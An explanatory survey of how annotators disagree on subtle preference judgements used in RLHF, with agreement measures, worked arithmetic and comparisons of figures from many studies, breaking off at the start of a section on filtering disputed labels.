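# Annotator disagreement on subtle preference judgements, and whether more annotators, better guidelines or bigger reward models can reduce it

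## How preference labels are collected and agreement is measured

Human judgements about which of two responses is better partly shape the behaviour of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people paid to make these judgements are called annotators. They often disagree, especially on subtle comparisons, where neither response is clearly better or the choice depends on how a reader weighs qualities such as brevity and detail.

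Some researchers treat annotator disagreement as error around a shared standard, some treat it as a real difference in values or taste, and others doubt that the annotators had a settled preference in the first place. The obvious remedies are more annotators, better guidelines (the written instructions on what counts as better), and bigger reward models, which learn to imitate the annotators' judgements. To judge these remedies, a reader needs to know how preference labels are collected and what the usual agreement figures measure.

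### From a prompt to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on such judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

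Preference data start with a prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks how to sleep better. An early language model might answer in a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, while a current one might return a formatted plan with headings and bullet points. An annotator reads both responses and records which is better. This record, called the preference label, is a relative judgement, so the chosen response may still be incorrect.

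Annotators usually answer on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint. It reduced these ratings to a binary preference, A or B, before training the reward model, and others have done the same.

For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared responses from 17 language models, producing over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They had six options, from "much better" through "slightly better" in either direction, plus a way to reject both responses, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software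 engineering experience. There was no option for a tie, so an annotator who saw no difference between two responses still had to pick one. The dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), left out ties to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences.

Developers usually build the reward model from the instruction-trained language model by adding a small layer that outputs one number for each response. In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator takes part in this step, so the annotators' disagreements affect it only through the reward model's scores.

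RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and train on the results. Developers also use preference labels produced by other AI systems. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. Human preferences matter most where no program can check the answer, typically for style and tone.

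### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Developers train the model to minimise −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the labels. This loss is larger when the rejected response gets the higher score.

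Suppose ten annotators judge one pair of responses and seven choose A. If the developer trains on all ten labels, the loss for that pair is smallest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. The model can therefore represent the 70–30 split, but only as a small difference in quality. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the training data contain a single label for A and no record of the split.

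The formula assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that the labels are, in Lambert's phrase, a "noisy reflection" of it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this means that preferences must be transitive, a single number must capture everything that makes a response good, and it must not matter which annotator supplied the label. When two annotators choose differently, the formula treats their choices as random draws from the same probability distribution.

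Real preferences break these conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. The survey also notes that people's preferences differ, and that pairwise choices alone cannot show which types of annotator are in the pool.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no statistical test on anonymous A-or-B labels can distinguish between three explanations for an even split. Every annotator may be wavering, half may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or nobody may have a preference and the forced choice makes them pick at random. All three situations produce identical data. To tell them all apart, researchers have to both ask the same people again, which exposes a firm split, and let people abstain, which exposes the hidden ties.

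Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the standard reading of disagreement as mostly random error holds when annotators share an understanding of the criteria, have stable views and use an interface that records those views accurately. They think comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions, but it is doubtful that subtle comparisons do.

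### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. If two people judge ten pairs of responses and choose the same response in seven, their agreement is 70 percent. With larger panels, researchers compare every possible pair of annotators. Four people who split three to one form six pairs, three of which agree, so agreement on that item is 50 percent.

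A little algebra shows how far disagreement can go. Let p be the share of people who prefer A, and draw two people at random from a large population. The chance that the first prefers A and the second B is p(1 − p), and the reverse order is equally likely, so the two disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

When 90 percent of people prefer A, two random annotators disagree 18 percent of the time. When 70 percent do, they disagree 42 percent of the time. The maximum comes at an even split: writing p as ½ + d turns the expression into ½ − 2d², which can never exceed 50 percent. (Two particular people with opposite tastes can of course disagree about everything. The limit applies to random draws.)

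Agreement on binary labels ranges from 50 to 100 percent, so figures in the sixties are less impressive than they look. If every item in a dataset had the same split, 63 percent agreement would mean that about three-quarters of people chose the majority label on each item.

**Kappa** corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

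κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When annotators pick each side of a binary label half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, so observed agreement of 63 percent gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26. The correction for chance is larger when one label dominates. If two annotators each choose A nine times in ten without reading anything, they will agree on 82 percent of items, but their kappa will be zero. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger panels. Weighted kappa gives partial credit on graded scales, so "slightly better" against "much better" counts as a smaller disagreement than opposite preferences.

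**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Suppose two annotators judge ten pairs, differ on two of them, and give ten labels for A and ten for B in total. Observed disagreement is 0.20. Two labels picked at random from the pool of twenty would differ with probability 10/19, or 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, which is 0.62. If each annotator chose A five times, kappa on the same labels would be 0.60, and the difference between the two measures shrinks as the number of items grows. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that researchers can use alpha with any number of annotators, with missing data and with graded scales.

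**The intraclass correlation (ICC)** measures agreement on numerical ratings. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or noise. If the items contribute a variance of 2 and everything else contributes another 2, the ICC of a single rating is 2/4, or 0.50. Averaging four raters cuts the unwanted variance to a quarter, or 0.5, so the ICC of the average is 2/2.5, or 0.80. The average is more reliable even though the raters agree with one another no better than before. If one annotator always scores a point lower than another, the difference counts as error in an ICC for absolute agreement but not in an ICC for consistency.

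A single study can call for several of these measures. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had 46 contractors grade search results from 0 to 4, a task related to judging chatbot responses. Alpha suits the individual grades. The researchers also averaged the grades of at least three people for each document, and the ICC can measure how reliable those averages are. Finally, they used each person's grades to infer which of two search systems that person preferred, and pairwise agreement or kappa suits those preferences. The resulting figures could differ widely even though they would all describe the same people.

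### Why figures from different studies do not line up

Counting ties lowers measured agreement considerably. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot responses. On the first turn of the conversations, two annotators agreed 63 percent of the time with ties counted and 81 percent with ties dropped. Dropping ties removes the cases in which at least one annotator found the responses hard to separate, which cuts the number of votes behind the figure from 721 to 479. It also raises chance agreement from about 33 percent, with three possible answers, to 50 percent, with two.

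The same percentage agreement can therefore correspond to different values of kappa. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites Anthropic's 2022 work, in which researchers agreed with their annotators 63 percent of the time. If the labels were binary and balanced, that gives a kappa of 0.26. The 63 percent in Zheng and colleagues gives a kappa of roughly 0.45, because the chance rate there is 33 percent.

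Ties remain a problem for kappa, because it drops when two raters declare them at different rates, even if the raters never prefer opposite responses. In *LH-Bench* (2026), human experts declared a tie in 13.1 percent of comparisons and an AI judge in 26.9 percent. A finer scale reduced the judge's rate to 13.8 percent, but kappa rose only from 0.073 to 0.082, so the difference in tie rates can explain little of the poor agreement there.

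Panel size also affects measured disagreement. How often two annotators differ and how often at least one panel member dissents are separate measures, and the second rises with each added annotator. The table applies both measures to the same population, assuming independent annotators and no ties.

| Share who prefer A | Two annotators differ | Any dissent among three | Any dissent among four |
|---|---|---|---|
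| 90% | 18% | 27% | 34% |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 59% |
| 70% | 42% | 63% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an any-dissent measure in *Diverging Preferences*. They count a comparison as diverging when its annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In a dataset with four annotators per item, 39 percent of comparisons diverged, and in one with three to five, 24 percent did. Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give pairwise agreement, and no simple formula converts between the two measures.

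Filtering can raise measured agreement without any annotator changing their mind. The raw labels in Wang and colleagues' 2024 dataset had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each item and discarded items where even those three differed widely. It reached 0.878 once they also removed items whose average label was a tie. This may be a sensible way to clean data for training a reward model, but it removes a good share of the subtle comparisons along with the noise. The 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for the 2025 dataset was also calculated after removing outlying labels and high-disagreement items, so it is weak evidence of how often two of their annotators would agree on a new comparison.

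In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined a hand-picked sample of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He also warns against the customary labels, which call a kappa above 0.21 "fair" and one above 0.41 "moderate". That scale was devised for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation.

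### What a remedy could improve

Suppose again that 70 percent of people prefer A. Two annotators chosen at random will disagree 42 percent of the time. Hiring a thousand annotators lets a developer estimate the 70 percent figure to within about three points, but it doesn't change how often any two of them disagree. A reward model that has learned the split exactly, but has no information about the person whose preference it is predicting, can do no better than guess A every time and be right 70 percent of the time. Increasing the model's size alone does not raise that limit.

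People who say they want to reduce disagreement may therefore want to make annotators agree more, estimate the average judgement more precisely, or build a model that predicts what an individual will prefer. Better guidelines are mainly meant to increase agreement by changing how people judge. More annotators make the estimate of the average more precise. Bigger reward models are an attempt to predict individual preferences, and their success depends partly on whether the labels include any information about who gave them.

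## How often lay and expert annotators disagree

By one rule of thumb, annotators disagree 30 to 50 percent of the time on subtle tasks, whether they are lay people or experts. That means pairwise agreement of 50 to 70 percent. Published figures for close comparisons support the lower half of the range. Across whole datasets, which mix close comparisons with easy ones, disagreement usually runs between 20 and 40 percent. When experts check a response against stated facts, disagreement can fall below 1 percent.

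### The early RLHF papers

Three papers from 2020 to 2022 shaped how developers apply RLHF to language models. Researchers still quote the papers' agreement figures, which don't all measure the same thing.

In the earliest study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI hired freelancers to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. Two freelancers chose the same summary 72 percent of the time. The researchers did the same task and agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, give or take four points. On summaries of news articles, freelancers agreed with one another 66.9 percent of the time.

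The annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. The 72 percent therefore comes from people selected partly for agreeing with the researchers. The researchers also left out comparisons in which someone was indifferent, so random choices would have produced 50 percent.

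OpenAI's next paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), introduced the InstructGPT models and covered a much wider range of requests, from brainstorming to answering questions. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 percent. The margins of error, about one and a half points each, do not overlap, so the screening evidently wasn't what made people agree.

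To collect data faster, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and the best and worst of the nine are usually easy to tell apart. If the published rates include such easy pairs, they understate how often people disagreed about the close ones.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest of the early figures. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with the two OpenAI projects. The paper gives no rate for agreement between two crowdworkers.

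Their method gives some reasons to expect lower agreement. The researchers largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant, and chose them for the quality of their writing and conversation, without checking whether their judgements matched anyone else's. Crowdworkers also judged replies to their own messages, so a researcher who checked the labels afterwards may not have known what the person who wrote the message wanted.

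### Close comparisons and easy ones

Agreement varies widely within a single project. When Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared two summaries written by the same trained model, they agreed about 65 percent of the time. When one summary came from a less trained model and the other from a person, they agreed about 80 percent of the time. The people and the criteria were the same, so the rise in disagreement from 20 to 35 percent came from the summaries being compared. Agreement rose to about 95 percent in cases the researchers had discussed, but those judgements were no longer independent.

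*HREF* (2024), a later benchmark of how well models follow instructions, separates easy comparisons from ordinary ones even more clearly. Researchers tested 50 online workers on ten comparisons with an obvious winner and hired 16 who got at least nine right. Four of these annotators then judged each ordinary pair of responses. Each annotator agreed with the others 67 percent of the time on average, ranging from about 60 to 74 percent across 11 types of task. People who rarely made mistakes on easy pairs still disagreed on about a third of the ordinary ones, so inability to do the task is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

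A comparison can be easy even when the two texts are nearly identical. Stiennon and colleagues asked some annotators to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then showed the old and new versions to other people. These evaluators preferred the edited version 84 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. A small edit that corrects who did what to whom can make the choice easy, whereas two quite different responses may be hard to choose between because one is thorough and the other is brief.

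Agreement can also be much lower than in the early RLHF papers. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), online workers read 200 pairs of texts and chose the one that better served a particular outcome. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.17, which corresponds to roughly 59 percent agreement if they picked each side about equally often. Their task was harder than most annotators' because they had to judge how well a text would serve a purpose, rather than just say which one they liked.

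How often annotators agree about the same responses depends partly on what they are asked. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data, two annotators judged each of 119 examples. They agreed 84 percent of the time on whether a response was acceptable, but 72 percent of the time on which of two responses was better. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because if most responses are acceptable, two people will often agree on that by chance.

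*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an AI assistant should apply remembered user preferences, has an extreme example of the same problem. On one question, two annotators agreed 97.75 percent of the time, yet their kappa was −0.01. They had given almost every item the same label, so chance alone would have produced 97.77 percent agreement. They agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether a remembered preference applied to a situation, and there the kappa was 0.985, which means their agreement was far above chance.

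When the same two people had to pick out every acceptable reply from a set of candidates, their selections matched exactly only 62 percent of the time. The other 38 percent overstates how often they disagreed about any one reply, because a single difference makes the whole set a mismatch. If two people agreed on each of four replies 89 percent of the time, independently, they would match on all four only 63 percent of the time.

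### Professionals judging professional work

Even in unusually careful comparisons, experts often disagree. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as a legal memo or an engineering design, and had people from the relevant occupation compare an AI system's work with a human professional's. The graders did not know which was which, although the style sometimes gave it away. Agreement between graders was 70.8 percent, even though they spent more than an hour on the average comparison and wrote detailed justifications.

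This is not plain pairwise agreement. Each grader's verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders is

1 − |first verdict − second verdict|.

Two identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. *How Far Can Camels Go?* used the same scoring. The missing 29.2 points therefore combine opposite verdicts with ties against a preference. Suppose that in 20 percent of cases one grader declared a tie and the other did not. Those cases would account for 10 of the missing points, and opposite verdicts in 19.2 percent of cases would account for the rest. The graders would then have given different verdicts in 39.2 percent of cases. The disagreement rate would be below the 30 to 50 percent range if only opposite verdicts count, but in the middle of it if ties against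 a preference count too.

Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest AI models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's. The 70.8 percent figure is an average over the models OpenAI tested, so it would probably have been lower if all of them had been close to the human standard.

For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians decided whether a model's response met a written criterion, for instance about asking for missing information or sending someone to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the test's creators put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75 percent, depending on the category. Physicians would therefore disagree 25 to 45 percent of the time, which is close to the rule of thumb.

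The underlying labels suggest less disagreement than that. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases, mostly two per case, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. The rate ranged from 19 to 30 percent across seven categories, which means pairwise agreement was roughly 70 to 81 percent.

The most likely explanation is that the headline range of 55 to 75 percent uses a different measure. HealthBench evaluates its automated grader with macro F1, which gives equal weight to "pass" and "fail" verdicts even though the physicians passed 77 percent of responses. For two physicians, the F1 for "fail" is the number of cases both failed divided by the average number each failed. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "pass". With a 77 percent pass rate and 22.5 percent disagreement, macro F1 is about 0.68, well inside the headline range, while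 kappa is only about 0.36.

Physicians also disagree about patients, so these rates are not unique to AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75 percent concordance overall but only 48 percent on borderline abnormal cells. They also cite disagreement rates of about 30 to 40 percent in radiology.

However, professionals can agree almost perfectly on some questions. Like GDPval, Google DeepMind's MKA benchmark has AI systems produce reports, spreadsheets and slides for realistic jobs. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks against a list of pass/fail criteria. Any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. The experts marked about 30 percent of the criteria as failed, so they weren't simply passing everything.

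Singh and colleagues had expected this result, because the criteria specify things that graders can look up, such as a calculated value, the permitted margin of error or a required field. Another expert had decided what a good answer must contain when writing the criteria, so the three graders only had to check whether it was there. The GDPval graders, by contrast, had to decide for themselves how much a formatting mistake should count against a sound analysis.

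The near-total agreement in MKA depends on criteria that leave little to judge. HealthBench shows that a pass/fail format alone does not ensure such agreement. Its physicians also marked responses against written criteria, but they often had to use clinical judgement to decide whether a response met them.

### Experts compared with lay annotators

These studies gave different tasks to different people, so they can't show whether experts agree more than lay people would on the same material. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared experts and lay people more directly, using AI replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice.

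Annotators judged whether each reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's own account of who was to blame. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies. Using a simplified version of the same scheme, 94 American adults recruited online rated those 60 and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply.

Agreement between the two trained annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for offering another view and 0.40 for endorsement. Among lay raters, the ICC was 0.29, 0.27 and 0.08 respectively. The difference in measures is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the kappa used here weights large disagreements much more heavily than small ones, and this form of kappa is usually close to an ICC.

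The evidence is weaker for endorsement than for the other two behaviours. With only two trained annotators and 60 replies, the 95 percent interval for their agreement on endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64 and overlaps with the lay raters' interval. The experts also found endorsement the hardest of the three to judge.

When both experts marked a reply as containing a form of endorsement, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 of 30 cases. The lay raters also rated the AI's replies about equally helpful whether it answered as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role, although it endorsed the user's account more often as a friend. Lay raters may therefore miss something that experts would consider important, and their preference labels would then barely reflect it. But the task was to recognise specific behaviours, which training should help with, so these results don't show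 that trained people would agree more than others about which reply they preferred.

Stiennon and colleagues found no such advantage in overall preferences. On one set of summaries, the freelancers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers had trained the freelancers to share their standards, so this result is weak evidence about untrained members of the public.

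MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses, is the best suited to this question. Each comparison has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Many of the comparisons were close, and after removing long texts, *ResponseRank* counted 26 percent of the labels as ties. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, but this figure combines all four annotators, so it can't show whether the experts agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did. The dataset does keep the two groups' labels separate.

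*Whose Gold?* (2026) limits its main analysis to comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, then checks whether the two groups agreed. It describes the groups' disagreement on individual comparisons as large. Yet six language models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels were used. The disagreements evidently did not favour any model consistently enough to change the order. Someone who only wants to rank a few models may therefore lose little by hiring crowdworkers, but a reward model trained on the individual labels will learn different preferences depending on which group supplied them.

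Few other datasets allow this check. *Whose Gold?* also considered PRISM, a large international collection of chatbot conversations, but only one participant rated each conversation. The original release of HelpSteer2 contained averaged scores without annotators' identities.

### Where 30 to 50 percent holds

The table compares the rates. Readers can check the rule of thumb only against the rows that give percentages. The dates are publication dates.

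| Source and date | Task | Annotators compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Choose the better summary | Trained freelancers | Pairwise, no ties | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Choose the better summary | Researchers | Pairwise, no ties | 73%; about 65% on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Compare responses to instructions | Two groups of contractors | Pairwise | 73% and 77% |
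| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Choose the more helpful reply | Researchers with crowdworkers | Average agreement | About 63% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?*, 2023 | Choose the better response | Two annotators per item | Half credit if only one says "tie" | 72% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Choose the better chatbot response | Mostly graduate students | Pairwise | 63% with ties, 81% without |
| *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, 2024 | Choose the text that better serves an outcome | Online workers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.17 |
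| *HREF*, 2024 | Choose the better response | Screened online workers | Each person against the others | 67% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | Compare professional work | Professionals | Half credit if only one says "tie" | 71% |
| HealthBench, 2025, as cited by Borgohain and Mariathas | Pass/fail on medical criteria | Physicians | Headline range, probably macro F1 | 55–75% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026 | The same HealthBench labels | Physicians | Cases without a split | 77.5% |
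| Singh and colleagues, 2026 | Pass/fail on factual criteria | Domain experts | Pairwise | 99.8% |
| Chi and colleagues, 2026 | Recognise three behaviours | Clinically trained annotators | Weighted kappa | 0.80, 0.69, 0.40 |
| Chi and colleagues, 2026 | Recognise three behaviours | Lay people | ICC | 0.29, 0.27, 0.08 |
| *PairPref*, 2026 | Pick every acceptable reply | Two annotators | Exact match on the whole set | 62% |

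For close comparisons between two responses, 30 to 40 percent is a fair estimate of disagreement. The OpenAI researchers disagreed on 35 percent of their hardest pairs. The *HREF* annotators disagreed 33 percent of the time on average and up to 40 percent on some types of task, and the online workers with a kappa of 0.17 disagreed about 41 percent of the time. For preference datasets as a whole, a quarter to a third is a better estimate when people have to choose one response. The 30 to 40 percent range does not apply to factual checks like those in MKA, even when experts are checking difficult work.

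The upper end is much less plausible. Random pairs of people can disagree on an A-or-B label at most 50 percent of the time, and a whole dataset would reach that rate only if every comparison split people evenly. The labels would then predict other people's choices no better than coin flips. None of the two-way comparisons in the table has a disagreement rate that high.

A disagreement rate of 50 percent is possible, and less alarming, when annotators can also declare a tie, because it is then better than chance. Some of the higher reported rates, such as Zhang and colleagues' 39 percent for MultiPref, count any dissent within a panel rather than disagreement between two people.

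Experts agree with each other about as often as lay people do when giving an overall preference. In GDPval, professionals who spent an hour on each comparison agreed about as often as freelancers choosing between two short summaries. The professionals had a harder task, so expertise may still reduce disagreement, but expertise and time together are not enough to bring disagreement on overall quality close to zero.

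Any general rate of disagreement also depends on studies reporting their own rates, and many don't. As the first section noted, 26 of the 55 papers in Caban's sample gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Another five, including Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, gave only a raw percentage. These omissions may well be less common among all papers, because five of the 55 involved no rating of their own and Caban chose the sample to illustrate different kinds of failure.

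Caban found the same contrast as GDPval and MKA when he checked his own coding. He and three AI models independently read every paper. Their alpha was 0.83 on which agreement measure each paper reported, which they could look up, but 0.54 on whether that measure suited the study, which they had to judge.

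## The view that disagreement is error around a shared standard

On this view, either one response in a pair is better or the two are equally good, and a preference label is an imperfect measurement of that fact. Annotators who disagree are applying the same standard, and at least one of them has misapplied it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds this view, which treats labels as evidence, in Anthropic's 2022 project. Its researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for their light filtering of crowdworkers. That hope makes sense only if there is an answer for the crowd to converge on.

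### Slips

Annotators read long responses quickly, often for hours. A tired annotator may miss a wrong date or overlook half of what the prompt asked for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that an annotator may reward a confident response even when it is wrong.

The best evidence of how common slips are comes from a related task. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 items by whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and write a sentence justifying each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, including their own, without being told who had written which. They did not uphold 11 percent of their own labels. In one case an annotator had apparently read "5 or 6 cents" as dollars, and all four later rejected the label.

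Even a modest rate of slips affects many items when each item has several labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that annotators identified errors in their own labels on 37.6 percent of the items, about what independent slips would produce with almost four labels per item. Removing labels that the annotators who gave them no longer supported raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item, down from about 1.8. The items came from a collection already known for disagreement. The annotators also saw one another's explanations, so some may have changed their minds without having made a slip.

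### Responses of nearly equal quality

Even annotators who make no careless mistakes will disagree if two responses are close enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if annotators perceive the underlying scores with random variation, and the variation in the difference between two scores has a standard logistic distribution. That distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the variation can easily reverse the order of two scores that differ by 0.5.

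Suppose two annotators have the same underlying scores, and both score A 0.5 higher than B. Each chooses A with probability 0.62, so they disagree 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47 percent, of the time. The last column of the table also assumes that each annotator records the opposite of what they meant, by mistake, one time in ten.

| Score gap | Each chooses the better response | Two annotators disagree | Disagreement with 10% slips |
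|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 43% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 31% |

Annotators disagree more than 30 percent of the time when the gap is below about 1.5, so a disagreement rate of 30 to 50 percent is not by itself evidence that they have different values. Slips hardly matter when the responses are close, but they add ten percentage points to the disagreement rate when the gap is 2.

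Random variation can also produce disagreement across a whole dataset, even when everyone has the same values. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with 300,000 labels, all drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula. Random variation made 33.6 percent of the labels favour the option with the lower score. Two annotators who behaved like this would disagree between 34 and 45 percent of the time, depending on how the errors were spread across comparisons.

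Researchers can test this account by having annotators judge the same pair twice. If the errors are new each time, annotators should contradict their own earlier labels as often as they contradict someone else's. Disagreement should also be highest when quality is hardest to judge, and physicians do disagree most about borderline responses.

### Estimating the true labels

If true labels exist but nobody has recorded them, researchers can still estimate which annotators tend to get them wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, which are subject to errors of measurement. The problem is circular, because measuring an annotator's accuracy requires the true labels, and working out the true labels requires knowing whom to trust. Their method alternates between the two:

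1. Guess the true label of each item, usually from the share of votes for each option.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates: how often they answer B when the true label is A, and how often they answer A when it is B.
3. Treat the error rates as correct and recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

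In step 3, the probability that the true label is A is proportional to

(share of items whose true label is A) × (probability of each annotator's answer if the true label is A),

with one factor for each annotator. The same calculation for B gives the other side, and the two are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose A and B are equally common, and Ana is currently estimated to be right 90 percent of the time and Ben and Cal 60 percent each. Ana chooses A, while Ben and Cal choose B. The probability of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is the true label, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is. The probability that A is the true label is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 80 percent, even though the majority chose B. In the next round, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for Ana and 0.2 each for Ben and Cal.

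The method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it in a simulation where each product had a correct category. The method recovered the correct labels 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote, but its advantage fell to 3 to 3.5 points when no annotators were deliberately wrong.

The basic method has no measure of how hard each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that adds one. In GLAD, the probability of a correct label is logistic(ability × ease), so on an item with an ease of zero even the best annotator is right only half the time. GLAD can therefore represent a close comparison without lowering anyone's estimated ability, but it still assumes that every item has a correct label.

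Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid-Skene method to preference labels. They explicitly assume that "a latent true preference exists." They say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer, but the calculation still gives each comparison one true label, which can be A, B or a tie.

Annotators' average reliability was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where random guessing would score 0.33. The HelpSteer2 figure is hard to interpret because that dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity.

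The method also found many more ties than a simple vote did, with the share of comparisons rising from 12 to 29 percent in MultiPref and from 12 to 32 percent in HelpSteer2. One would expect this if many responses were nearly equal in quality, but it could also look like a tie when annotators with firm preferences split evenly.

Huang and colleagues then removed the inferred ties from the training data for language models and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. With one standard training method, a Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent, though most of their other results showed gains.

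### Filtering out disputed labels

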